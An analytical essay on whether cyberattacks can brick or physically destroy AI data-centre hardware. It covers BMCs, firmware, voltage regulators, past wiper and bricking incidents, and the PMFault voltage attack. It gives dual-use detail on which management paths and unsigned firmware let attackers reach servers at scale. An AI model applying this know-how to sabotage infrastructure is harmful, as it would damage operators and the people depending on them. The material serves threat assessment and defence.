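# Destruction of AI hardware by cyberattack, and the knowledge such an attack requires

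## What it means to destroy AI hardware by cyberattack

Destroying AI hardware by cyberattack means using malicious software or stolen remote access to disable the computers that train and run AI models. Most of these computers are servers built around accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic used in AI. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). An attack may cause physical destruction, which is damage that software cannot undo, so someone has to replace the damaged part. Or it may cause functional destruction, known informally as bricking, in which the attacker erases or corrupts the software a device needs to start. The hardware is then undamaged but unusable until someone repairs the device.

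How easily a cyberattack can destroy AI hardware now matters for strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on what they describe as the "relative ease" of such sabotage. Their examples include cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often and attacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a similar standoff, lists the key methods of sabotage among its open research questions. The ease of destroying hardware also affects whether anyone could stop a rogue AI by disabling the world's accelerators, an idea that AI-safety writers discuss under the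 phrase "burn all GPUs".

The claim that destroying hardware by cyberattack is easy predates the current AI boom. *Stop Software Attacks From Destroying Your Servers* (Rubens, 2011) reported a warning by the security researcher Itzik Kotler that malware able to physically destroy servers was simple to create, unlike Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Some engineers doubt that software can do this to a GPU at all. They point out that a centrifuge spins fast enough to tear itself apart, whereas a GPU has no spinning parts, and that its owner may keep spares in storage, where malware can't reach them.

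*Navigating the Threat Landscape for Cloud-Based GPUs*, by Huq, Lin and colleagues, gives some support to those who doubt that a cyberattack can destroy chips. They rated ten kinds of attack, and physical destruction is not among them. The nearest is the "overdrive fault attack", which disturbs a chip's accuracy and reliability. They thought it unlikely because it requires physical access or specialised techniques. They rated attacks that only deny people the use of a GPU as common and easy to launch. The omission of physical destruction is weak evidence that it cannot happen, but it does suggest that researchers who study attacks on GPUs were not worried about it.

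Part of the disagreement is about the word "destroy". Hendrycks and colleagues need only a project that stalls, while the sceptic means a chip that no longer works, so both could be right. News of real attacks has the same ambiguity. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on defending AI infrastructure, repeats a 2024 claim by hackers linked to Ukraine's security service that they had "virtually destroyed" a data centre serving Russian military and energy operators. This could mean that they burnt out the machines or only erased the disks.

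### The parts of an AI server

The DGX H100, a server from the leading accelerator designer, NVIDIA, contains most of the relevant parts. It weighs about 130 kilograms and holds eight GPUs with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Two CPUs, called host processors, run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. They have a separate two terabytes of memory. Eight network cards link the GPUs to those in other servers so that many machines can work on one model, and two more cards connect the server to storage and to its administrators. The server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts through six power supplies.

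Voltage regulators are circuits on the board between the power supplies and the chips. They lower the supply voltage to the roughly one volt that a modern processor runs on and hold it steady as the load changes. Many have a small controller that takes its settings from software.

The server's board also has a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to monitor, restart and update the server remotely. It reads temperature, voltage, humidity and fan speeds, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes that BMCs operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. The DGX H100, for example, needs three working power supplies to start, and with fewer, only the BMC runs.

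Newer systems spread the same parts through a rack. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes the GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack and needs up to 142 kilowatts. That produces more heat than fans alone can comfortably remove. In the closely related GB200 rack, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, pipes carry liquid to metal plates fixed on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the rest. Power shelves convert mains power to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a bar that runs the height of the rack.

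One cooling option in Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* is a coolant distribution unit inside the rack, which takes heat from the liquid and has two pumps that a technician can swap while it runs. Outside the rack, most large sites have cooling towers or chillers, water pumps, switchgear and generators. The industrial computers that control this equipment are called operational technology, and they often belong to a different team from the one that looks after the servers.

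So no single program runs an AI server. Control is divided roughly like this:

| Part | Software that controls it |
|---|---|
| Host processors and their memory | System firmware (the BIOS or UEFI) starts them, then the operating system takes over |
| Accelerators | A driver in the operating system, together with firmware on the GPU board |
| Voltage regulators and power supplies | Small controllers with their own settings or firmware |
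| BMC | Its own firmware, independent of the operating system |
| Network cards | Their own firmware; some also carry a processor that runs a separate system |
| Power shelves and coolant units | Controllers and firmware in the units themselves |
| Chillers, pumps, generators, switchgear | Operational technology belonging to the building or the utility |

Firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware beneath the operating system, appears in nearly every row. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has separate entries for the BMC, the BIOS, the power supplies, the drives, several kinds of switch and logic chip, and the GPU board. NVIDIA's firmware list for a full GB200 rack also covers the power shelves and network switches. An operator has to keep a good copy of the firmware for each of these components, and an attacker might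 try to corrupt any of it.

### A scale of damage, ordered by repair

The most useful way to compare two attacks is by the repair each would require. The repair largely determines whether an administrator can do the work remotely, whether a technician has to visit the machine, and whether a supplier has to provide a part.

| Step | Repair needed | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart | A frozen laptop works again after its owner switches it off and on |
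| 2 | Reinstall the software | A virus wipes an office computer, and the IT department puts a fresh system on it |
| 3 | Restore firmware remotely | A broadband company mends a faulty home router by sending it new firmware |
| 4 | Restore firmware by hand | A phone will not start, and a repair shop reloads its firmware through a cable |
| 5 | Replace a board | A power surge burns out a washing machine's control board, and a mechanic fits another |
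| 6 | Replace the chip or plant | A car engine seizes after running without coolant, and the garage fits a new engine |

Step 1 is an interruption and destroys nothing. Steps 2 to 4 are functional destruction. *Firmware Corruption* (2019), an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines the technique as overwriting firmware so that a device becomes inoperable or cannot start. The result is usually step 3 or 4.

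Steps 5 and 6 normally mean physical destruction, but not always. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, written by Regenscheid for the US standards institute NIST, warns that an attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable "perhaps permanently", or until the original manufacturer reprograms it. An operator who cannot reprogram a board or wait for the manufacturer to do it will throw the board away, even though every component on it still works. That counts as step 5 because the scale classifies damage by the repair it needs, whatever the cause.

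The difference between step 3 and step 4 is larger than it looks. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA's update guide lists 85 minutes to update the CPU-side components one after another, including nearly 25 for the BMC, and just under 11 minutes for the GPU board. These times are for routine updates of a healthy machine, so a repair is unlikely to be faster. If the work can be done over the network, an operator can repair many servers at once, and a large group need not take much longer than one. If someone has to work on each machine in person, the total labor grows with the number of machines.

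Some parts fall between the two. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* describes updates through a remote management interface, but some components start using their new firmware only after every power supply has lost mains power and regained it. An administrator can do this remotely if the sockets can be switched remotely; otherwise someone has to unplug the power supplies by hand.

Data centres routinely replace parts. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has procedures for fans, power supplies, memory, drives and network cards. The GPU board is harder to replace. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* calls for a torque screwdriver and special brackets, which Lenovo recommends keeping on site, and warns that the firmware may need updating afterwards. Each GPU has its own socket on that board, so a technician can in principle replace a failed board and keep the GPUs. Step 6 is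 therefore separate, and covers cases where the accelerator itself is destroyed or where the loss is a chiller or transformer for which no one keeps a spare on site.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that covers almost the whole scale. Deleting a project's code is step 2 at worst, and a project with good backups would lose days of work but no hardware. GPUs that "fail more often" could be crashing in ways that a restart fixes, or wearing out early and needing replacement. An attack on cooling might end at step 1 if the servers shut themselves down in time. *Securing the Stack* says that cooling failure can lead to "hardware destruction", but it makes the claim in half a sentence and describes no mechanism, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would reach step 6.

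### Why access to an operating system is not enough

An intruder with administrator rights over a server's operating system can stop training runs, delete files and wipe disks. This may be ruinous for the owner, but it is still step 2. To reach a higher step, the intruder must get past whatever separates the operating system from the hardware.

The operating system changes a chip's voltage or opens a coolant valve by sending a request to a driver, which passes it to firmware. The firmware acts on the request within limits that its maker chose. To change those limits, an attacker would generally have to change the firmware, which is why MITRE advises operators to guard the privileged accounts that can replace it. Many devices also reject firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Beyond the firmware, there may be an interlock that shuts equipment down when a limit is passed. Engineers often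 wire interlocks so that software cannot override them.

Other parts are entirely outside the operating system's control. In NVIDIA's reference design for the GB300, each tray of GPUs has a network card controlled by its own processor rather than by the host. That processor passes traffic to the host. The card also has its own BMC. In the GB200 rack, the BMCs connect to a management network through dedicated switches. Industrial controllers run the chillers outside the building, and the server may have no connection to those controllers.

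The BMC's separation from the server's operating system also helps the attacker. The NSA calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an intruder who controls it can run a server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. Reinstalling the operating system does not clean a corrupted BMC. An assessor who learns that "the attackers had full access" therefore needs to know which computer they had access to, since a server contains several and the building around it contains many more.

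### The assessor's questions

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. An early question is whether software can damage the part at all and, if so, up to which step. For example, if a supposed threat to burn out GPUs would only switch them off, it is a step 1 problem, and the assessor can treat it as an outage.

If the damage goes further, the operator may be able to repair it with a stored copy of the firmware, or may need a programming tool, a spare board or help from the manufacturer.

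The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the type of attack. To write malware that erases disks, the attacker needs to know a common operating system, and that knowledge carries over from one site to another. Misusing a cooling plant requires process knowledge, which is an understanding of how a particular installation behaves and what protects it, and much of that may not apply at another site.

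An attack could affect many machines if they share a weakness or a cooling system. A fault in one model of BMC may exist in every server that uses that model, though the attacker still has to reach each server. Supermicro offers a coolant unit with a capacity of 1.3 megawatts for racks that draw 125 to 135 kilowatts each, so one unit could serve about ten racks, or some 700 GPUs. Losing the unit might damage those GPUs or only stop them.

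Recovery time comes last because it depends on all the other answers. A thousand servers at step 3 may be back in service the same day if the management network still works, while ten servers at step 6 will be out until the supplier delivers.

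## How past attacks disabled equipment and what repair it needed

The best-documented mass attacks on computers erased or corrupted software without destroying the electronics. The trouble this caused the owner depended mostly on which software the attackers damaged.

### Wiped disks

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon overwrote the disks of office PCs at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Shamoon was a wiper, which is malware that erases data or software to make systems unusable. Aramco said on 26 August that the attack had hit about 30,000 workstations and that its main internal network services were working again. The PC hardware was undamaged, so this was step 2 on the repair scale. According to some later press accounts, Aramco bought new hard drives in bulk, presumably because replacing a disk was quicker than cleaning it.

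NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread by itself through company networks. The shipping company Maersk, among the worst hit, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to its chairman. Reinstalling software can go that fast because the same installation image can be used on thousands of machines, but lost data can only be restored from a surviving copy. Maersk reportedly recovered its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy offline before the malware could reach it.

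### Corrupted firmware in PCs, modems and routers

CIH is a virus that a Taiwanese student wrote in 1998. On 26 April 1999, its most common version overwrote part of the hard disk and then tried to overwrite the BIOS, the PC's start-up firmware. The second step worked only on certain types of motherboard, and only if the BIOS chip was writable. A PC with an overwritten BIOS could not start, so its owner could not reinstall Windows. A repair shop had to reprogram or replace the chip, and if the manufacturer had soldered the chip to the board, replacing the whole board could be cheaper. Worldwide totals for CIH are rough estimates that combine PCs that lost only data with PCs that would not start, so they don't show how many boards needed this kind of repair.

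The same uncertainty applies to BrickerBot, malware that attacked cheap internet-connected devices in 2017. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control security, describes two versions. One, active from 20 to 25 March, mostly attacked Ubiquiti network equipment with outdated firmware. The other attacked Linux devices that still had default or built-in passwords. The alert gives no number of damaged devices. BrickerBot's supposed author later claimed more than 10 million, which nobody has confirmed. IBTimes UK's *BrickerBot* reports 1,895 attacks, but these were attempts against decoy devices that the security firm Radware had put online.

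On 10 April 2017, an attack bricked customers' modems at Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, and cut off their connections. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* put the number of customers affected in the thousands, and the company said the attack had hit a single modem model, the Zyxel HN51. Customers took their dead modems to the company's offices to exchange them. Replacements soon ran out, according to Tripwire, and the remaining customers had to leave their modems and wait. The last customers got a replacement on 22 April, twelve days after the attack, according to Security Intelligence's *Did an IoT Device War Take Down Sierra Tel?*. BrickerBot plausibly caused the damage, but this has not been established.

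In July 2017, malware disrupted modems used by subscribers of the Indian state provider BSNL who had kept the default password "admin". Deccan Herald reported the company's statement that it had reconfigured the modems and restored service to a few thousand subscribers. Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017) gave a figure of nearly 2,000 modems. Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* put the number at 60,000 and questioned whether BrickerBot was responsible. The estimates differ by a factor of thirty, so the scale of the attack is unclear, but the reported repair shows that an attacked modem does not always need replacing.

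The attack on the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is much better documented. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that an intruder entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and large numbers of modems dropped off the network in about 45 minutes. Viasat gives the number only as "tens of thousands". CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case study from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites the EU's cybersecurity agency for a figure of at least 27,000.

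Viasat's staff worked out within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' flash memory, according to *Defending KA-SAT*, the summary of their talk at the DEF CON security conference. They found no damage to any electronic component, and a factory reset could restore a modem completely. Some modems received a fix over the air. Viasat decided that replacing the others was most efficient, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems. The damage was therefore step 3 or 4, although the company often treated it as step 5, so counting the replaced modems as destroyed would overstate the damage.

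The effects also reached equipment that the attacker never touched. CCDCOE says that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany were offline for several weeks. "Offline" here means that their operator had lost remote contact with them; the turbines kept generating power.

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, an attack disabled hundreds of thousands of home and small-office routers at one US internet provider. Black Lotus Labs (2024), the research team of the network company Lumen, does not name the provider, but heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* identifies it as Windstream. Customers saw a steady red light on their routers. Resets did not work, according to heise online, and support staff told customers that the whole unit had to be replaced. Black Lotus Labs could recall no other attack that had required replacing so many devices.

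The number of devices disabled is also uncertain. Black Lotus Labs first put the total above 600,000, then changed this to "hundreds of thousands" in June 2024 after hearing from a vendor or partner. It now thinks the attack mainly hit routers made by ActionTec, and that other models may have disappeared from view because the provider was trying to contain the damage. Its most solid measurement is that about 179,000 internet addresses showing an ActionTec device vanished between one day's public scan and the next. There is no public figure for how long it took to replace the routers.

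The cause is also partly a guess. Black Lotus Labs found that routers at the provider had been in contact with servers distributing Chalubo, a common remote-control trojan. It suspects that the attackers used Chalubo to fetch a destructive program, which the lab never recovered. It also argues that a faulty update from the manufacturer would have hit the same models at other providers. This is a good argument against blaming the manufacturer, but the provider could have sent a bad update to its own customers. Sabotage is still the likelier explanation because of the traces of Chalubo.

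### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025 an attacker sabotaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. Most of the detail comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams. The attacker targeted the unstaffed substations that connect the farms to the grid, entering through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had its factory password.

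The attacker's next step varied with the device. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers for remote supervision, and the attacker loaded these with corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. On Mikronika controllers, the attacker deleted the system's files. At two sites the attacker also deleted files from protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. The relays shut down and would not restart. Wiper malware erased the data on some operator PCs. The attacker left the software intact on the small adapters that connect older equipment to the network, but reset them, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses, so engineers had to regain access before they could use them.

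The farms kept generating throughout, but the grid company lost contact with them and could not control them remotely. CERT Polska judges that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. Its account of the farms gives the number of sites, but not the number of controllers or the repair time. A controller that restarts endlessly probably can't accept a fix over the network, which would make the damage step 4 or 5. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that industrial devices that do not verify their firmware "can be permanently damaged", but this general warning doesn't establish how many of the Polish controllers were beyond repair.

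The same attacker had less success at a combined heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there dating back to the spring, and by December the attacker had the administrator accounts needed to send a wiper to machines across the network. Security software detected and blocked the wiper.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, briefly lost the use of some equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attacker stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system, then locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They began at about 7:30, half an hour after the trouble started, while the attacker was still in the network. Customers lost neither heat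 nor electricity.

Backups could fix some of the controllers at that plant within hours, but at least one did not recover. The attacker had used this controller to get in and afterwards corrupted its partition table, the record of how its storage is divided. A factory reset did not repair the table, and the plant's staff could not get the controller to start again.

### What the damaged equipment had in common

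| Attack | Step | What the devices shared | Repair and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIH, 1999 | 4 or 5 | Certain motherboards with a writable BIOS | New or reprogrammed chip, or new board; no reliable times |
| Shamoon at Aramco, 2012 | 2 | Windows on one company's network | Main network services back within 11 days |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | 2 | Windows on one company's network | Reinstalled in 10 days |
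| Sierra Tel, 2017 | Treated as 5 | One modem model | Replaced within 12 days |
| Viasat, 2022 | 3 or 4, often treated as 5 | One network for managing modems | Nearly 30,000 replacements shipped in five weeks |
| US provider, 2023 | Treated as 5 | Mainly ActionTec routers at one provider | Replaced; time not published |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Probably 4 or 5 for many controllers | A few makes of device and factory passwords | Not published |
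| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Mostly 2 | Controllers reachable from one compromised device | Short outage; one controller did not restart |

In all of these cases, the targets had something in common that helped the attackers, though it was not always the equipment model. At Viasat it was mainly a shared management network, because whoever controlled it could reach every modem it served. In Poland it was mainly shared passwords. CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so a single stolen login may have given access to many of the farms.

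Small differences between devices also protected some of them. In Poland, the attacker failed to guess the password on operator PCs that did not have the default one, and left those PCs undamaged. The attack on the substations seems to have been partly automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next devices in that part of the network. At the smaller heat plant, CERT Polska found that the attacker could not connect to one maker's motor drives, probably because the attacker had not learned which network port they used. These cases suggest that an attack that works on one machine may not work on every machine in the building, though an operator cannot rely on this kind of luck as a defence.

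Weak checks on firmware made the damage worse. The Hitachi controllers in Poland accepted a corrupted firmware file because they did not check it for the maker's signature. Hitachi had added a signature check in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on. Of the four versions in use at the farms, only the newest included the check, and no owner had enabled it. Enabling it might not have stopped the attack, because a flaw that Hitachi has since fixed let attackers bypass the check.

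Signature checks would not have prevented every attack. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its firmware images or its update process. The modems carried out valid commands from their own management network, which a check on new firmware would not have blocked. Nor would it have stopped the attacker who logged in to the Mikronika controllers with full administrator rights and deleted files. An operator also has to restrict who can send management commands and how many machines one account can reach.

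Whether the owner repaired or replaced a device depended a lot on price. A home modem may cost less than a technician's visit, and sending a new one is easier than talking a household through a repair, so replacement figures are a poor guide to damage. The 2023 routers that Black Lotus Labs describes as permanently inoperable were so for their owners, but no published examination shows that a workshop with the right equipment could not have reloaded their firmware.

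### How far an AI server resembles a modem

The BMC is the part of an AI server most like a home router. Both keep their software in flash memory, and many BMCs also run a version of Linux. BMCs in a large cluster may be even more alike than the modems at Sierra Tel, since operators buy servers by the thousand and try to keep them on the same firmware. BMCs also connect to a management network. As in the Viasat attack, an intruder who takes over that network may be able to send harmful commands to many machines without breaking into each one separately.

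The equipment hit in the Polish attack is more like a data centre's power and control equipment than its servers. Large data centres have their own substations, protection relays and industrial controllers, sometimes from the same manufacturers. Destroying a controller does not necessarily destroy the equipment it controls. The wind farms kept generating after their remote controllers failed, and a data centre might likewise keep its power while its staff lost the ability to monitor the substation remotely. But a plant that depends on its controllers from minute to minute could stop, as the steam turbine did.

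The share of devices that Viasat or the US provider replaced is probably far too high an estimate for AI servers. The biggest difference is that an eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its owner has a strong reason to try reprogramming a chip by hand before giving up on the machine. The servers are also in one building with technicians nearby, whereas Viasat's modems were spread across homes in several countries. And a server with a ruined BMC still contains eight working GPUs, whereas a modem with ruined firmware is useless to its user.

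If AI hardware did have to be replaced, though, its operators would be worse off than Sierra Tel or Viasat. Sierra Tel ran out of replacement modems after losing a few thousand, even though the modems were cheap, and AI operators are unlikely to keep spare boards for a whole fleet. Viasat could ship nearly 30,000 modems in five weeks because modems are a mass-market product. No past case shows that a supplier could deliver as many server boards in that time.

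### Whether any attack has disabled AI accelerators in large numbers

As of early October 2026, no publicly confirmed cyberattack has permanently disabled a large number of AI accelerators. Researchers have corrupted server firmware in laboratories, and drone strikes have damaged data centres, but neither was a cyberattack on a working AI fleet. No bricking attack launched in 2026 appears to be as well documented publicly as the one in Poland.

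The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence that large attacks have not happened than that small ones have not. A company that lost tens of thousands of accelerators would struggle to hide it from its customers and suppliers. If its shares were listed in the United States, it would normally also have to disclose the attack within four business days of judging it material to investors. Private laboratories, military users and many companies in other countries do not have the same duty, so they could keep a serious loss secret for longer.

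The victim of a smaller attack might not recognize it as an attack. The smaller Polish heat plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors' engineers who were on site that day, and it reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of similar events, and the analysis took more than three months. AI operators routinely replace failed parts, so they could mistake a few dozen bricked servers for a bad batch or a botched update.

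Evidence is also easy to lose. The attacker in Poland reset the firewalls at the wind and solar farms, which destroyed much of the record of the attack. Staff at the heat plant erased more of it when they reset their controllers to get the turbine running again. The destructive program from the 2023 router attack is still missing.

Outsiders would have less evidence of an attack on AI servers than they had of the 2023 attack on routers. Black Lotus Labs noticed the router attack because customers were complaining on public forums, and it estimated the damage by counting routers visible on the internet. AI servers are usually on private networks, where outsiders can't count them, so the public would probably depend on the operator to report the loss.

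## Can software physically damage a processor?

Most of the attacks described so far left the electronics working, but software can also ruin them. Two researchers have used software to destroy server processors, and badly chosen voltages have accidentally worn out desktop processors. This evidence comes from CPUs and gaming cards, so it may not apply to the accelerators in an AI data centre.

### How voltage and heat damage a chip

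A processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In each one, a layer of insulation a few nanometres thick separates the part that controls the switch from the part that carries the current. Too high a voltage can break through this layer and leave a permanent short circuit. This can happen in a fraction of a second, before the chip heats up, so good cooling does not prevent it.

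Heat usually takes longer to do damage. Extreme temperatures can melt solder and crack the materials around the chip, but ordinary overheating mostly speeds up wear. Transistors slow down with use, and the current gradually moves metal atoms along the chip's thin wires until a wire breaks. Engineers often estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of wear is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to set off the wear process. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a chip wears out about three times as fast at 105°C as at 85°C, so one that would have lasted ten years at 85°C might last a little over three at 105°C. Replacing chips that often would be expensive for the owner, but the damage is too slow for an attacker who needs the chip to fail within a month.

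Excess voltage also produces heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly αCV²f, where C is the capacitance of its circuits, α is the fraction of them that switch in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Because the voltage is squared, raising it by 20% raises this power by 44% at the same clock speed.

An attack could destroy a chip at once or make it age early. An ageing chip needs increasing voltage to run at its normal speed, so it starts to crash or produce errors at a voltage that used to be enough. The owner might not notice for months.

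### What normally prevents the damage

A chip's manufacturer specifies the voltages and temperatures at which the chip can safely run. These limits protect the chip only if a circuit or program enforces them.

Processors are usually well protected against overheating. A modern processor slows itself down, or throttles, when its sensors show that it is too hot or using too much power. If the temperature keeps rising, a thermal shutdown cuts the power, and on many chips this works in hardware without the operating system. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have one temperature threshold for slowing down and a higher one for shutting off. An attacker who only makes a chip work hard, or slows its fans, will therefore usually cause the server to slow down and then switch itself off, which is step 1 on the repair scale.

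Temperature sensors help much less against a sudden excess of voltage. Voltage regulators often have a current limit, which cuts the supply if a short circuit draws too much current, but by then the chip may already be damaged. Restricting who can change the voltage protects the chip better. Researchers found that software could lower the voltage of Intel processors far enough to cause errors in their calculations, and Intel responded with an update that disabled the control they had used (Chen and Oswald, 2023, *PMFault*). But many server boards have another way for software to reach the voltage regulator.

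### The destruction of two Xeon processors

Chen and Oswald, of the University of Birmingham, studied a widely used Supermicro server board, the X11SSL-CF. The processor on this board tells the voltage regulator what voltage it needs. The regulator also accepts commands over a separate power-management connection, which the BMC can use. Because of weaknesses in the BMC, an attacker could use it too.

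Chen and Oswald assumed an attacker who already had full administrator rights over the server's operating system. The attacker did not need to touch the machine or know the BMC's password. That is a lot of access to assume, but ransomware gangs routinely gain it, and Chen and Oswald suggest that a gang could threaten to destroy processors unless the owner paid.

The processor was an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6, which Intel rates for 0.55 to 1.52 volts. Chen and Oswald raised the voltage far above that range, which permanently destroyed the processor within a few seconds and left the server unable to start. They destroyed a second, identical processor the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons. Two chips are a small sample, but the result is convincing because the researchers measured the voltage directly and engineers would expect it to cause this damage. The regulator had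 a current limit, but software could change it. It had no fixed limit on voltage, which Chen and Oswald consider the fundamental fault.

They also examined four other boards, with mixed results:

| Board | What Chen and Oswald achieved |
|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | Permanently destroyed two processors |
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Lowered the voltage until the servers crashed; did not try to damage them |
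| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Switched off the processor's power; someone had to cut the mains power in person to recover the server |
| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | No successful attack |

Chen and Oswald could not run destructive tests on the X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F because the boards belonged to a third party, but they believe both are as vulnerable as the first board. The ASRock board had a regulator from a different manufacturer, and without its documentation they could not set a precise voltage. They thought someone with the documentation might be able to destroy a processor on that board too.

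Supermicro acknowledged the problem in 2022 and said it was looking into fixes for its 11th-generation boards. It had already designed its 12th generation when it heard from the researchers. One board from that generation, the X12DPi-NT6, checks the signature on new BMC firmware and blocks direct commands to the regulator. Intel examined its own server boards and did not find them vulnerable. Chen and Oswald still recommend regulators with a hardwired voltage limit, because an attacker might find a way to reach the regulator that signed firmware doesn't block.

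PMFault shows that malware can physically destroy servers, but it does not support Itzik Kotler's 2011 warning that such malware was simple to create. A different regulator limited the attack to an outage, and a newer board from the same company stopped it altogether. Such differences would not protect a large AI cluster whose servers all have the same board.

Chen and Oswald did not test an accelerator. They mention graphics cards only as a possible starting point for an attack, because a card with compromised firmware might be able to send commands to the CPU's voltage regulator. A GPU in an AI server gets its power through regulators on its own board, and the failure of a small Xeon from 2017 does not show whether those regulators would accept a command to set a dangerous voltage.

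An attacker could still stop an AI server by destroying its host CPUs. The GPUs, which account for most of the server's price, would be undamaged but idle until a technician replaced the CPUs.

### Two accidents with ordinary software

In 2021, some EVGA GeForce RTX 3090 graphics cards failed while their owners were playing a test version of Amazon's game New World. A game has no special control over a card's voltage, so the failures seemed to show that any demanding program could destroy a GPU.

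EVGA X-rayed the failed cards and found that the cause was poor soldering around the transistors that regulate their power. It had received about two dozen dead cards, according to PC Gamer's *EVGA explains why some of its RTX 3090s were blowing up*. All came from early production in 2020, and EVGA said the faulty batch made up "significantly less than 1 percent" of the RTX 3090s it had sold, according to Wccftech's *Poor PCB Soldering Design Impacted EVGA’s GeForce RTX 3090 Graphics Cards*.

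The game may have triggered the failures. It had no limit on its frame rate, the number of images a card draws each second. According to Notebookcheck, the magazine PCWorld's theory is that the rate jumped from about 100 to over 800 when players opened a menu, causing a voltage spike. EVGA did not confirm this. Amazon added a frame-rate limit and EVGA offered to replace the dead cards, according to HotHardware's *EVGA Identifies This Root Cause For GeForce RTX 3090 Failures*.

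So an ordinary program can break a card that has a manufacturing defect, though the great majority of cards survive it. An attacker who could run programs on a fleet of GPUs, but could not change their voltage, might break some weak cards in the same way. In a data centre the number would probably be small, because months of AI training put cards under severe stress and would already have exposed many of the weak ones.

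Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors are a better guide to what excess voltage can do to healthy chips. Many became unstable after months of use. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* traces the fault to a circuit that distributes the processor's clock signal and ages unusually fast at high voltage and temperature. As the circuit ages, the chip's timing drifts and the computer becomes unstable.

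Much of the excess voltage came from Intel's own microcode, which is low-level software inside the processor that Intel can update. The microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long, sometimes when the processor was idle or lightly loaded. It also let the most powerful models keep running fast when they were already hot. Some motherboards also supplied more power than Intel's guidance allowed.

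Hannaford lists microcode updates from June and August 2024, and a later one that combined them and corrected the voltage requests at light load. The remedy for the motherboards was to restore Intel's default settings. The August update limited requests above 1.55 volts, and Intel described it as preventive, for processors that did not yet show symptoms. No update can reverse the ageing. In *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*, Intel told customers with unstable processors to contact Intel or the company that sold them the computer.

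No reliable figure exists for the share of processors affected. TweakTown's *Intel officially responds to 13th and 14th Gen CPU instability reports* repeats one developer's claim that all the affected processors it tested had failed within three to four months. The claim covers only that company's machines and can't be extended to the millions of processors Intel sold.

The Intel fault shows that software can wear out working chips on a large scale by setting their voltage somewhat too high. It would be hard to copy deliberately, since Intel's processors reject microcode updates without a valid signature from Intel. The motherboard settings are more vulnerable because they are outside the processor. But even with millions of chips exposed, the damage took months to appear and was uneven, so an attacker could not have chosen the week in which a rival's computers failed.

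### Corrupted memory on undamaged chips

Some attacks on GPUs sound physical but change only data. In the best known, Rowhammer, an attacker reads one row of memory over and over. Memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, and the repeated reads can drain charge from neighboring rows until a 1 becomes a 0 or the reverse. The memory cell still works, and writing the correct value back repairs the error.

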